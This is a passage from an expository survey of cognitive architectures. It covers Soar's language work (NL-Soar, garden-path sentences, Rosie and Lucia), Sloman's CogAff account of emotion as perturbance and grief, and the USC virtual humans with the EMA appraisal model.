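| | the situation model does not already show this person as wealthy | pragmatic |
| THEN | choose the sense "wealthy" | lexical |
| | attach the word to the verb | syntactic |
| | mark the person as wealthy | pragmatic |

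The rule includes neither the food sense nor its failed test. It requires a person, not specifically a barber, so when NL-Soar later reads "The chef is rich", it attaches "rich" and updates both models in one step. But the rule also requires the word "rich", so it would not help with "The chef is poor".

Other sentences need more than a link. In "Mary loves the barber", the word "the" has nothing to attach to when it arrives. NL-Soar searches ahead in a copy of the Language space, finds that an empty place for the coming noun would connect "the" to the rest of the sentence, and only then creates that place. In "Mary knows Sharyn loves the barber", the system first treats Sharyn as the object of "knows". When "loves" arrives, an operator called snip cuts that link. The ordinary link operators then make Sharyn the subject of "loves", and the whole clause becomes what Mary knows. Chunking turns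 these sequences into single-step rules too.

### Sentences that people misread

NL-Soar keeps only one interpretation at a time, so it can commit to the wrong one. Readers do this too, and their errors can be used to test the model. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck when they reach "fell". The sentence means that the horse that was raced past the barn fell. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence. "The car driven past the station stopped" has the same structure but causes no trouble, because "driven" can't be a main verb there.

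Richard Lewis, Newell's doctoral student, made such sentences the core of his thesis, *An Architecturally-based Theory of Human Sentence Comprehension* (Lewis, 1993). He collected 26 types of garden path and compared them with ambiguities that readers resolve without noticing, like the one about Sharyn. He also collected 17 types of sentence that readers fail to understand even though they are unambiguous, such as "The dog that the man that the cat chased bit ran away". "The dog that the man bit ran away" has one clause fewer and is easy to understand. Lewis included 26 types of acceptable embedding for comparison.

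Lewis compared NL-Soar with people mainly by working out whether it could arrive at the right structure for each type of sentence, then checking this against whether readers could. The human evidence came from readers' acceptability judgements, supplemented by reading-time experiments. He applied the theory to more than 100 types of structure and reports a success rate of about 90%. A shorter conference paper, also called *An Architecturally-based Theory of Human Sentence Comprehension*, gives the number as over 80. Most of the examples in the thesis are English, but some are Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Hebrew and German.

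The test is fairly demanding because it includes both hard and easy cases. A model that could repair any mistake would handle the sentence about Sharyn, but it would also read the one about the horse without difficulty, which people don't. NL-Soar's failures come from limits that Lewis imposed to keep processing fast. Snip can cut only certain recent links, so it cannot undo some early mistakes. The system also keeps a small index of places where words can still attach, limited to two sites. In the sentence about the dog, the man and the cat, three subjects still need verbs when the first verb appears. Even so, the 90% score covers constructions that researchers had singled out for what they reveal about parsing, so it does not indicate how much ordinary text, such as a newspaper, NL-Soar could have read.

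Lewis also considered reading speed. Skilled readers average about 240 words a minute, though their eyes may rest on a word for anywhere from 50 milliseconds to a full second. Soar fixes how long an operator takes, so NL-Soar predicts an average reading rate without any number that Lewis could adjust to fit the data. Because Soar can fall back on slow reasoning, he could also model a reader who misreads a sentence, goes back over it carefully, and reads it correctly the next time. He describes this as the first explicit model of deliberate recovery from a garden path.

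### What chunking did not learn

Before NL-Soar read the sentence, people had already written into it everything it needed to interpret "rich": both senses of the word, the rule about word order, and the fact that people can be wealthy. Lehman and her co-authors call chunking in NL-Soar a way of compiling knowledge "rather than a language acquisition mechanism". Practice changed how the system arrived at a meaning, but not which sentences it could interpret.

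That set was small. In 1991 the system covered about 75% of the basic English grammar in a standard textbook. Its general knowledge was a simple hierarchy of classes, and it had no knowledge of how sentences combine into a conversation or a story. Lehman and colleagues expected that they could add such knowledge without losing speed, since chunking would integrate it automatically. Their expectation about speed was reasonable, but it did not address who would write the knowledge.

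### Pilots in a simulated war

TacAir-Soar, Soar's largest application, flies simulated military aircraft so that human trainees have realistic allies and opponents. Laird's group began it in 1992. It has more than 8,000 rules, which shows how much knowledge could be written by hand for a domain with clear limits. A companion system, RWA-Soar, flies helicopters.

In 1997 the US military ran a continuous 48-hour training exercise called Synthetic Theater of War. TacAir-Soar flew all the simulated American fixed-wing aircraft, making about 700 flights. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999), in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, report that the system could carry out most of the missions that American forces fly in such aircraft. The simulated pilots pursued several goals at once, kept track of the situation around them, coordinated with people and with each other, and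 accepted new orders in flight. Jones and colleagues say the innovation is mainly in scale and integration. The exercise is good evidence for both, because one set of mechanisms supported all these abilities together throughout, under realistic conditions.

The exercise is weaker evidence about language because the pilots communicated in standard military language, which is far more predictable than ordinary conversation. NL-Soar itself was built into an experimental version of TacAir-Soar. It was also part of NTD-Soar, a 1994 model of the NASA official who coordinates tests before a Space Shuttle launch. That model combined reading, listening, simulated vision and knowledge of launch procedures.

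### From typed instructions to Rosie

A system can get around the shortage of hand-written knowledge by learning from what people tell it. In *Toward a Soar Theory of Taking Instructions for Immediate Reasoning Tasks*, Lewis, Newell and Polk (1989) gave an early NL-Soar instructions in elementary English for a psychology experiment. It was to read four premises, such as "A plate is left of a knife", then read a statement, say "true" if the statement was true, and stop. The system turned these instructions into a model of its own future behaviour. When told to begin, it had no rules for the task and reached an impasse, so it looked up the next action in that model and performed it. Chunking during this process produced rules that could perform the task directly.

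Newell wanted this for a scientific reason. Psychologists who model an experiment usually write the program for the task themselves and can adjust it until it fits the results. If the program reads the same instructions as the volunteers, they have less freedom to adjust it. Lewis and colleagues had NL-Soar acquire two other tasks this way, checking sentences against pictures and solving syllogisms, but presented no direct behavioural evidence that people take instructions as it did. In 1993, Scott Huffman's Instructo-Soar combined NL-Soar with further knowledge about using instructions and learned new procedures from them.

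Work on reading continued separately at Brigham Young University under the name XNL-Soar. McGhee (2012), in *Using a Cognitive Architecture in Incremental Sentence Processing*, extended the range of grammar the system covered and added the construction of meanings. XNL-Soar still repaired its mistakes with snip operators, but it drew its knowledge of words from WordNet, a large dictionary-like database that links words by meaning, and from collections of text that people had annotated. Two experiments used Soar's memory for facts to help choose between possible structures. Some of the system's knowledge now came from data gathered outside the project, as did nearly all the knowledge in the statistical systems that were overtaking hand-written grammars.

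Rosie, which Laird's group began in 2011, takes instructions from a person while controlling a real or simulated robot. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, sudoku and river-crossing problems. For each one, the instructor explains the goal, the legal moves, what counts as failure, and what any special terms mean, such as "captured". Rosie generalises from a single lesson. It has also learned to make deliveries on mobile robots and, in simulation, to patrol a building and raise the alarm if there is a fire.

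Peter Lindes built Lucia, the part of Rosie that understands sentences. Lucia uses a stock of constructions, each pairing a form, such as a word or a type of phrase, with a meaning. As each word arrives, Lucia selects the constructions that fit, joins them to the structure so far, and connects them to objects the robot can perceive. By the end of a command to pick something up, Lucia has produced a message telling the rest of the robot which action to take and on which object. In *Constructing Meaning in Small Increments*, Lindes faults earlier models, including Lewis's, for stopping short of full comprehension, which he defines as producing a meaning that an agent can act on. Seeing whether a robot carries out the right action provides a check on understanding that readers' judgements of sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell" can't.

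Lucia correctly understands several hundred sentences about games, puzzles and navigation. Lindes reports that it can handle several orders of magnitude more sentences than he used to develop it, though he expects that it will never match human generality. At 50 milliseconds per decision cycle, and nearly nine cycles per word, it would process 138 words a minute. This is close to the speed of speech but well short of the target that Lehman and her co-authors set.

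Lindes also points to evidence that doesn't fit his model, Lucia, which finishes processing each word before it starts the next. Electrical recordings from the brain show responses about 400 and 600 milliseconds after a word begins, by which time one or two more words have usually arrived. He suggests that the architecture might let the processing of words overlap, or that the later signals might come from checking earlier predictions. The recordings are also hard to reconcile with NL-Soar, which processed words one at a time too.

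Lucia gets its grammar more directly than NL-Soar got its single-step rules. Lindes writes the constructions by hand in a grammar file, and a program translates them into production rules. Rosie can learn a new game and some of its vocabulary from conversation, but it therefore cannot learn a new way of building sentences. Lindes had an early proposal for how a system might acquire grammar in small steps, as he had built it up himself when missing knowledge kept Lucia from understanding a sentence.

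### Where Soar stands

In 1990 Newell gave Soar a "no" for the use of language. More than thirty years later, Laird raised this to "partial". He named Rosie as the best example, but noted that it cannot process unrestricted language and that other Soar agents do not automatically have its abilities. He regards language as something an agent's knowledge must provide, without special support from the architecture.

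Language was one of fifteen capabilities that Laird graded. He gave eight a "yes", including real-time operation and planning, and five a "partial", including emotion, which an experimental version of Soar had used as a source of reward. Common-sense knowledge and a sense of self got a "no". He wrote that even these grades may be generous, since a capability shown in a few agents may not be broad enough for general use. After 40 years of work, he felt that essential elements were still missing. He most missed the ability to start from the architecture and some innate knowledge and become competent across many tasks, and Rosie does not get far towards this without close human guidance.

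Soar is still in use. The Soar project distributes version 9.6.3 for free, along with software that connects it to robots, and held its annual workshop in May 2025. Soar's *Publications* page lists work from 2025 and 2026 on drones, lane changes in self-driving vehicles and assistance for factory workers. Other papers cover how an agent should resolve conflicts between its constraints, and how to translate Soar models into a form that a program can check mathematically. Such checking is easier to attempt when the knowledge consists of explicit rules.

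Some researchers now use language models to supply knowledge that Soar lacks. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. *CogRec* (2025), a recommender system, queries one when Soar reaches an impasse, and chunking then stores the answer as a rule.

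## CogAff: emotion as loss of control in a layered mind

The Cognition and Affect project at the University of Birmingham started from emotion, which was a late and experimental addition to Soar. The philosopher Aaron Sloman, working with Luc Beaudoin, Ian Wright and others, asked what would happen in a mind that had many motives and little time to think in a changing world. They argued that such a mind would sometimes lose control of its attention, and that many human emotions are such losses of control. The project began in 1991, but the idea dates from a 1981 paper in which Sloman and Monica Croucher built on Simon's theory of interrupts.

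In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) contrasts this approach with "shallow" models, in which a programmer creates a variable called "angry" or "frightened", lists the conditions that raise it, and attaches suitable behaviour. PARRY's fear and anger were variables of this kind. Sloman accepted shallow models for games and teaching, and had written one himself, with simulated robots that could be glum, surprised, neutral or happy. But he thought a theory of emotion should explain which mechanisms each emotion depends on, and therefore which animals, infants or machines could have it. A newborn baby, for example, may lack the mechanisms needed to feel humiliated when people laugh at its expression.

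### Nine boxes and an alarm

CogAff is a general scheme for describing possible architectures. It divides a mind into perception, central processing and action, and each of these into three layers. The reactive layer responds directly to what it detects. The deliberative layer works out what different actions would lead to, which requires a reusable working memory and a store of generalisations about the world. The third layer, which Beaudoin called meta-management, monitors and partly controls the system's own thinking, for example by postponing a decision about a new goal.

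The result is a grid of nine boxes. Perception has layers because the central layers need different information. A reflex may need only a flash of light, but a plan for crossing a river depends on seeing that the bridge is rickety. *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) gives seeing happiness in a face as another example of high-level perception. Action has layers too, because contracting a muscle and greeting a friend need different mechanisms. All the boxes can be active at once, and any of them can send information to any other.

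Deliberation may be too slow in an emergency, so the scheme includes an alarm system. It takes input from all over the architecture, looks for simple patterns, and can redirect everything at once, making an animal freeze or flee. Because it is fast, it is also crude and makes mistakes, though training can reduce them.

A design need not fill every box. Sloman suggests that a fairly sophisticated insect may have only reactive mechanisms and an alarm. Termites seem to build nests with air conditioning and nursery chambers without deliberating. He accepts that a purely reactive system could in principle do everything a person does. But it would need a stored reaction for every situation, and he guesses that a brain big enough to hold them all would not fit in the physical universe.

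### H-CogAff and three classes of emotion

H-CogAff is Sloman's proposal for how the normal adult human mind fits this scheme. All three layers are present and run at the same time, with none in full control. It also has one or more alarms, long-term memory, mechanisms that generate motives, and a filter that protects deliberation from interruption. A set of "personae" lets the same person bully in one setting and grovel in another.

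Sloman sorts emotions by the layer they depend on:

| Layer | Class of emotion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive, with its alarm | Primary | Being startled, freezing in terror |
| Deliberative | Secondary | Apprehension about a risky plan, relief |
| Meta-management | Tertiary | Infatuation, humiliation, thrilled anticipation |

A rabbit and a person in the path of a stampede may both freeze, but the person can also picture what is about to happen, so human fear can be more complex than the rabbit's. Sloman classes the states that appraisal models describe as secondary and tertiary emotions. He admits the classification is somewhat superficial, since it does not distinguish a moment's embarrassment from a humiliation that gradually affects someone's whole life.

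H-CogAff is hard to test. Sloman points out that infinitely many architectures could produce the same behaviour over a lifetime, so observing people's behaviour can never show which one they have. He narrows the choice by asking what could have evolved, what brain damage does, what AI researchers have managed to build, and what people notice about their own thinking. These considerations make a layered mind plausible, but they do little to establish how many layers it has, and Sloman calls some of the divisions a matter of taste.

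### A nursemaid with too much to do

Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, designed a small world for studying competing motives. A robot nursemaid looks after robot babies that wander around a nursery bounded by ditches. The babies can fall in, run out of battery power, become ill, or start hitting one another when an area gets crowded. The nursemaid can't move, so it relies on simple robot nannies to report problems and carry out its orders.

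The sender calculates each report's intensity by a simple rule. For example, the closer a baby is to a ditch, the more intense the signal. The intensity determines the insistence of the resulting motive, which is a quick estimate of how important and urgent it is. A motive reaches the nursemaid's deliberation only if its insistence exceeds the current threshold of an attention filter, and the threshold rises when the nursemaid is busy with something urgent. Both mechanisms have to be crude, because assessing every motive properly would use up the thinking time the filter is meant to protect.

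In one scenario, the nursemaid learns that one area has too many babies and that a baby elsewhere has a low battery. It deals with the crowding first by ordering a nanny to move a baby. It has just started on the battery when its parallel monitoring process finds that an older baby is missing. The nursemaid values older babies more, so this signal is intense enough to interrupt. It asks all the nannies what they can see, makes a note to start a search if necessary, and goes back to the battery. It has the baby taken to the recharging point and another baby moved out of that area to make room. There is still no news of the missing baby, so it sends a nanny to the one section it has not been monitoring. Meanwhile, it ignores another baby whose battery is also low.

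### When a motive will not stay away

The nursemaid copes here because it can stop thinking about the missing baby until the nannies report. Suppose the same motive kept breaking through the filter even after the nursemaid had decided that it could do nothing more for the moment. Beaudoin coined the word "perturbance" for this condition. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, define it as a state in which insistent motives tend to disrupt or otherwise influence higher-level thinking, and would do so even if meta-management tried to prevent it. Sloman treats these states as tertiary emotions because only a mind with some control over its attention can lose that control.

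The "even if" makes perturbance a tendency, which may exist before anyone has tried to resist it. In *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, Lloyd describes trying to write about grief while his one-year-old daughter practised opening and closing a cabinet door. He thought how terrible it would be to lose a loved one, felt a pang of love for her, and stopped thinking about the paper. He calls his feelings perturbances. Whether they meet the 2020 definition depends on what would have happened if he had tried to go back to work.

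Unlike Simon's interrupt, which is an event, a perturbance can lie dormant for weeks and then return. It can also slow deliberation or use part of its capacity without stopping it. An insistent motive doesn't have to be important or urgent. Beaudoin and colleagues give the extreme case of a tune stuck in someone's head.

### Grief

Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, used these ideas to analyse grief, drawing on bereaved people's descriptions. In their account, loving someone builds an attachment structure, a large, scattered collection of expectations, plans, mechanisms that generate motives about that person, and rules that make those motives insistent. They describe grief as the slow reorganisation of this structure after a death, with repeated perturbances.

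Suppose a man goes back to work after his wife's death. At six o'clock, when he used to phone her, a motive generator produces the wish to hear her voice. The rules that rate this wish developed while she was alive and the wish was worth acting on, so they still rate it as highly insistent. He is filling in a routine form and the filter's threshold is low, so the wish gets through. Deliberation finds no way to satisfy it. Meta-management sets it aside and directs attention back to the form, but this changes neither the generator nor the rating. A few minutes later he sees her handwriting on an envelope, and the wish returns. If the building caught fire, the threshold would rise and he might not think of her until he was outside, but his grief would still be there, dormant.

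This explains why knowing that someone has died does not stop the thoughts. In *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?*, Beaudoin (writing as luccogzest) compares the mourner to a driver who moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road. The driver learns the new rule at once, but many habits of looking, expecting and steering take much longer to change. Beaudoin also speculates that persistent motives towards an absent person evolved when separations were often temporary.

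The analysis is weaker on why grief hurts. Loss of control over attention is also typical of infatuation, which can be delightful, so the pain must come from something else, such as the mourner's evaluation of the loss. Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in *Commentary on "Towards a design-based analysis of emotional episodes"*, objected that the account reduced the role of grief to a need for cognitive reorganisation and neglected its other possible functions. Wright and colleagues offered their architecture only as an early step towards a better one and did not claim that the human mind works this way.

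### What ran and what stayed on paper

In 1991 Beaudoin was still writing the nursemaid program. The group then built a toolkit for trying out many designs, which Sloman and Poli presented in *SIM AGENT* in 1995. Unlike Soar, which comes with one architecture, SIM_AGENT lets the user choose one. In each slice of simulated time, every agent senses its surroundings and processes information before the toolkit carries out any actions or delivers any messages, so the order in which it runs the agents makes little difference. An agent can combine several sets of production rules with neural networks. The user can give each rule set more or less processing per slice, for example to make planning slow relative to perception and see what goes wrong.

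The first experiments were far simpler than H-CogAff. In one, a simulated robot with eight distance sensors learned to follow the walls of a box. It bumped into walls or lost its way around an obstacle in the middle when only some of its rules were switched on. It did better with all of them on, though it still sometimes got trapped. Another set of experiments used genetic algorithms, which improve designs by repeated variation and selection, to look for ways two agents could cooperate.

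The most relevant program was MINDER1, a partial version of the architecture for motives and attention that ran in a simulated world. *MINDER1* (Wright and Sloman, 1997) reports that perturbance emerged from the interaction of the program's parts. Sloman holds that a single example is enough to show that something is possible. By that standard, MINDER1 supports the claim that a program can get into a perturbant state without an emotion component, but it does not show that people's emotions arise in the same way.

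Catriona Kennedy, a doctoral student at Birmingham, applied meta-management to computer security. Sloman's *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008) explains that her system had several monitors that watched the main program and one another, and repaired any part that an intruder had altered. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to disable all the monitors at once. In 2001 Sloman wrote that the group was a long way from a system with all of H-CogAff's mechanisms.

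They built very little for language. The nannies report a flat battery with a short code that gives the robot, its position and its remaining charge, and the nursemaid's orders have the same form. Sloman's diagram of H-CogAff has no component for language. He did analyse how a system could represent beliefs it does not share, an ability that conversation requires. If a man thinks that fairies live in his garden and wants to keep them happy, a listener has to represent his goal without believing in fairies. Sloman suggests storing such information separately, so that the system does not act on it as its own belief. CogAff offers an explanation of why a grieving speaker keeps returning to one subject, but it does not explain how the speaker forms sentences.

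### Does intelligence need emotion?

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in 1994 that intelligence requires emotion. Some patients with damage to the frontal lobes lose certain emotions and also become bad at managing their lives. Many AI researchers adopted his conclusion.

Sloman calls the reasoning fallacious, because the damage may have disabled a mechanism that both abilities depend on. He compares this to a computer running several programs at once. When overloaded, it can start "thrashing", spending more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. Damage that limited the computer to one program at a time would stop the thrashing, but it would also remove the benefits of running several. It would not follow that a good computer needs to thrash. Sloman sees tertiary emotions as similar by-products of mechanisms that a mind with limited resources needs for other reasons.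 He does accept that some emotions, such as aggression in defence of a nest, have important biological roles.

The analogy shows that the brain damage alone does not prove Damasio's conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. A patient who had lost the tertiary emotions but could still manage complicated plans and competing goals would be better evidence for Sloman, but he offers no such case. He does say that people can learn to avoid some emotions and often live better for it, which suggests that people can be intelligent with fewer emotions, but not with none.

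Sloman also thinks that much of the dispute is about the word "emotion". In his view, intelligent action requires emotion if the word covers every motive and preference, but not if it means one part of a mind disrupting another, which often gets in the way of sensible decisions. He complained that people had misread the 1981 paper as saying that robots need emotions. Even the philosopher Margaret Boden, in a friendly commentary, took the 1996 paper to mean that emotions are essential to any complex intelligent system. Beaudoin reprints her commentary in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*.

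In the fullest reply, *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (2002), Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck of IBM admired Sloman's layers but thought the design might be unworkable unless emotion had a more central role. They wanted an emotion mechanism that would coordinate the layers, allow flexible responses to new situations, and help the system learn what things mean, acquire goals and act on them. Without one, they argued, designers would have to foresee every conflict between processes and write a response to it.

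Their evidence is that changing people's emotional state changes memory, perception and attention, and that good moods can help with learning and solving problems. This counts against the view that emotion is a by-product with no effects, but Sloman did not hold that view. A perturbance affects thinking by definition, and a by-product can still have effects. The experiments also show only that emotion influences thinking, not that thinking requires it.

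IBM's own design, Joshua Blue, is a network of concepts. Each concept has a valence, from negative to positive, and the system has an overall valence that acts as its mood. Activation flows more easily to concepts that match the mood, so a system in a bad mood should tend to recall bad experiences, as people do. Arousal changes how widely attention spreads and makes concepts more likely to enter consciousness, which in this design means that their activation has passed a threshold. The system has only two built-in motives, avoiding pain and seeking pleasure. Alvarado and colleagues expected natural language and common sense to emerge from experience in a rich social environment, but reported no experiment in which either did.

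Valence and arousal are always active in Joshua Blue, so they differ from the disruptions Sloman had in mind. He could accept them as useful kinds of evaluation and control without calling them emotions, and Alvarado and colleagues say that a different label would not change what such a mechanism does. One could test whether the mechanism helps by building the same agent with and without system-wide valence and arousal, giving both versions the same computing power, and comparing how they handle situations they were not prepared for. Joshua Blue was not tested this way, so the IBM argument gives a reason to try an emotion mechanism but does not show that an intelligent agent needs one.

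### The word comes back

Beaudoin had introduced the term "perturbance" to avoid arguments about what counts as an emotion. While he was away from the field, Sloman began to call the same states tertiary emotions. In *Why You Can't Stop Thinking About Them*, Beaudoin, again writing as luccogzest, explains that he strongly disagreed with the change. Many psychologists define emotions as episodes lasting a few hours at most, so calling grief an emotion invites an immediate objection.

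The 2020 paper revived the older word and applied it more widely, to worry, obsession, craving and limerence. Limerence is the psychologist Dorothy Tennov's term for the early, obsessive phase of romantic love. Beaudoin and colleagues suggest that limerence builds an attachment structure and grief dismantles one, which would explain why both fill the mind with thoughts of one person. Their proposal brings together states that psychologists often study separately. It is still mainly a theory, and they acknowledge that its concepts need to be made more precise and implemented in software. Beaudoin has since applied the theory to falling asleep.

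## Virtual humans and Soar-Emote: emotion by appraisal inside Soar

Sloman's group wanted emotions to emerge from the way a mind handles competing motives. Two other projects built emotion into Soar more directly, through appraisal, the judgement of an event against one's goals. A team at the University of Southern California gave emotions to simulated soldiers and civilians so that army officers could practise dealing with people under stress. Robert Marinier, John Laird and Richard Lewis at the University of Michigan argued that an agent must make most of these judgements anyway to act.

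### An accident in a Bosnian town

The Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California brought AI researchers together with writers and directors from the film industry. They built the Mission Rehearsal Exercise with money from the US Army and first showed it in September 2000. A trainee stands before a curved screen, 30 feet wide and 8 feet high, and talks to life-sized characters.

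Swartout, Gratch and colleagues describe the scenario in *Simulation Meets Hollywood*. The trainee plays a lieutenant on a peacekeeping mission who is going to meet his platoon and help quell a civil disturbance. At the meeting point he finds that one of the platoon's vehicles has collided with a civilian car. A boy lies badly injured, his mother is frantic, a crowd is gathering and a television crew starts filming. The lieutenant has to decide whether to stay and help or carry on with the mission. The session can end in four ways, depending on what he does.

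The platoon sergeant, the medic and the mother are virtual humans, meaning software agents control what they say and do without a script. The minor characters only play back recorded movements. Each agent's planner, dialogue manager and emotion model consist of Soar production rules that share one working memory, so each can use the others' intermediate results. The team chose this arrangement because separate groups were building the parts, and nobody could predict which results another group would need.

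Speech recognition, sentence analysis, gesture timing and speech synthesis stayed outside Soar because the team built them on existing software. In NL-Soar, Soar's operators worked out the meaning of each word, whereas in the virtual humans Soar received a finished and sometimes incorrect analysis from another program.

### From one order to four squads

In *Toward Virtual Humans*, Swartout, Gratch and colleagues trace what happens when the lieutenant says "secure the area". The speech recogniser converts the sound into the single most likely string of words. It also signals when the trainee starts and stops talking, and the characters use these signals to time their glances and replies.

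A parser converts the words into a frame, a small structure that records, for example, that the sentence is an order and which action it names. The parser combines fixed patterns, which give accurate results for wording the programmers expected, with a statistical method, which produces at least a partial frame when the words are garbled or unfamiliar.

The dialogue manager compares the frame with the sergeant's task model, a hierarchy of the actions the team might need to take. The current task is to render aid, and securing the area is one of its steps. The model records who is responsible for each step and who has the authority to order it. The sergeant is responsible for securing the area and the lieutenant has the authority to order it, so the order commits the lieutenant to the step, authorises it and obliges the sergeant to make sure it is done.

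The sergeant's planner works backwards from the team's goals to the steps that would achieve them, and it already favours this step. He answers "yes sir", which commits him too. Other choices leave more room for discussion, such as whether to send the boy to hospital by helicopter or by ambulance. The planner compares the likely results of each, and the sergeant can argue for the better one.

Securing the area takes several squads, so the agent forms a goal to announce the task and another to get the squad leaders' attention first. The sergeant calls them together and says he wants security on all sides. He sends the first squad to cover the arc from twelve to four o'clock and the second to cover four to eight. The other two take the remaining arc and the accident itself. When the agent perceives the squads moving, it infers that they have understood and ends the conversation.

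To produce each sentence, the virtual human chooses the content, generates several wordings and picks one. It then adds gestures, head movements and raised eyebrows, which a program called BEAT synchronises with the synthetic voice. The virtual human typically responds within three seconds. It looks away from the trainee while preparing a sentence, as people often do.

Appraisal runs alongside these processes. Whenever an operator consults or changes part of the task model, the agent's emotions about that part become available to the rest of the system. For example, a question about the injured boy brings up the sergeant's feelings about the accident, while an order to secure an area may arouse little emotion.

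### How EMA reads emotions off a plan

The emotion model is called EMA, after Richard Lazarus's book *Emotion and Adaptation*. Lazarus divided emotion into appraisal of a situation and coping, which is what a person does about it. In *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, Gratch and Marsella (2004) turned both into operations on an agent's plans.

EMA works on the agent's record of past actions, the present situation and possible future actions, with links showing which action causes or prevents what. Each state of affairs has a probability and a utility, a number from −100 to 100 for how much the agent wants it. These numbers represent what the agent believes and prefers, so they can be wrong about the world. EMA looks for actions that would help or hinder a state that somebody cares about. For each such effect it fills in an appraisal frame with these variables:

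| Variable | How EMA obtains it |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Checks whether the size of the utility exceeds a small threshold |
| Desirability | Takes the utility of the state, reversing the sign if the action prevents it |
| Likelihood | Takes the probability of the effect |
| Blame or credit | Assigns it to whoever performed the action |
| Controllability | Finds the action most likely to reverse a bad effect, or restore a threatened goal, and takes its probability |
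| Changeability | Estimates the chance that the situation will change without the agent's intervention |

The values determine which emotions arise. A desirable outcome produces hope if it is uncertain and joy if it is certain. An undesirable one produces fear or distress in the same way, and also anger if somebody is to blame for it. Guilt arises when the agent has caused something that another person finds undesirable. For all six emotions the strength is

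intensity = |desirability × likelihood|

EMA also fills in frames from the imagined viewpoints of others, so it can represent a winner's awareness that the loser is unhappy. One action can therefore lead to several conflicting emotions. EMA adds up the intensities of each type of emotion across the whole record to give a mood, which it uses to favour one emotion over another. If an event arouses equal hope and fear, an agent in a fearful mood will focus on the fear.

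Earlier appraisal programs needed rules for each subject, such as one that a goal in a football match is desirable if the agent supports the team that scored. EMA's rules mention only utilities, probabilities and causal links, so they apply to any plan a programmer writes in this form. This partly answers Sloman's complaint about emotions with hand-written triggers. But programmers still supply the utilities, which largely determine what an agent will find upsetting.

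Some of EMA's judgements are also crude. It assigns blame to whoever carried out an action, regardless of whether that person foresaw or intended the result, or acted under orders. It has no measure of urgency or unexpectedness, both of which mattered in Simon's account of interruption.

### A doctor's fear in numbers

Gratch and Marsella illustrate EMA with a simulated cancer specialist, Dr Tom. His patient Jimmy is eleven, has an inoperable tumour, and is in severe pain. A person plays Jimmy's mother, who asks Dr Tom to relieve the pain.

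Dr Tom wants to end Jimmy's suffering and at first thinks there is a 95% chance of doing so. The only way the planner finds is to give large doses of morphine. Dr Tom believes this would hasten Jimmy's death, which has a utility of −100 for him. He needs the mother's approval and thinks she is unlikely to give it, so his fear about hastening the death is small. His main feeling about the approval is hope that she will refuse. He has taken on the goal of relieving the pain and is now working towards a plan he would like to fail. This can lead him to try to persuade her to refuse.

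She approves, and the probability that morphine will hasten the death rises to 0.9, so the fear has an intensity of |−100 × 0.9| = 90. Dr Tom believes that Jimmy minds dying much less, with a utility of −20, so the fear he attributes to Jimmy has an intensity of only 18.

The approval has its own utility of −50 for Dr Tom, because it makes likely both the harm he dreads and some relief he values. It has now happened, so under EMA's rules it produces distress with an intensity of 50. The mother caused it, so he also feels equally intense anger at her.

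### Coping by changing beliefs

In EMA, coping is appraisal in reverse. The agent can weaken a feeling by changing the probability, utility, intention or judgement of blame that produced it, or it can plan an action that changes the situation itself.

Dr Tom can drop his intention to give the morphine. If he accepts that the death is unavoidable, he can give up the goal of preventing it, and the planner is then less likely to return to it. He can see a positive side to the death by placing more value on ending Jimmy's pain, or distance himself by lowering the utilities attached to the treatment. He can also decide that the mother has taken responsibility, which directs his anger at her.

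In the printed example, he uses denial and tells himself that morphine does not always hasten death. EMA lowers the probability that it will. If that probability fell to 0.7, for instance, his fear would drop from 90 to 70. His anger would also fall, because the mother's approval would seem less harmful.

If an agent could freely change its beliefs, it would soon believe it had no problems. EMA therefore makes each change in small steps and reverses it if events contradict it. Gratch and Marsella acknowledge that this is an unorthodox way to revise probabilities and only a partial solution. Altering beliefs this way suits a simulated person, who should sometimes deceive himself under stress, but it would be a serious fault in an agent whose estimates somebody relied on. The planner uses the same altered probabilities, so it may ignore a real threat.

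Gratch and Marsella describe EMA as, to their knowledge, the first computational account of coping. DAYDREAMER had already used rationalisation to weaken bad feelings, but EMA covers more coping strategies, and the changes it makes affect what the agent plans next.

### "What happened here?"

When the lieutenant arrives and asks the sergeant what happened, the question could refer to the accident, the soldiers assembling, the crowd forming or the lieutenant driving up. Dialogue programs often assumed that a vague question concerned the most recent event, which would make the sergeant answer that the lieutenant had just arrived.

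The team used the emotion model instead. The agent looks up its strongest appraisal of each event the question might refer to, then picks the event with the most intense one. The sergeant is upset about the accident, so he describes it. Swartout and his co-authors had expected integration to be mainly a chore, but they say this solution emerged only because one agent contained both a dialogue manager and an emotion model.

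The example shows that emotion can supply useful information for understanding language, but not how often the method picks the right event. A sergeant who was most upset about the accident might give the wrong answer to a vague question about the crowd. A rule that prioritized important or unusual events might work equally well without emotion. Gratch and Marsella concede that other mechanisms could produce similar effects, but they argue that using a single mechanism throughout makes the components simpler to design.

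Emotion also affects how the sergeant describes the accident. If he copes by blaming the other driver, he says that she rammed into them, shakes his head and waves a hand dismissively towards her. Otherwise he may say only that there was an accident. To choose between versions, the language generator represents the attitude it should express and the connotations of each candidate sentence as points in a space, then measures the distance between them. It also scores how much of the intended content each sentence includes. For example, "They were bumped" has gentle connotations but leaves out who bumped them.

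With several characters present, each agent had to determine whom the trainee was addressing, a problem that dialogue research had largely ignored. The team adopted a convention in which the trainee opens a conversation with a name or a role, such as "Sergeant", and the system assumes that the conversation continues until its purpose is complete or somebody closes it, as with "out" on the radio.

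Small differences in timing could make the agents behave differently on two runs with identical input, so programmers had trouble reproducing faults. The groups tested all their parts together about every two weeks and used stand-ins between these tests, including a fake speech recogniser that accepted typed text.

### Sixteen thousand sentences and fifteen cadets

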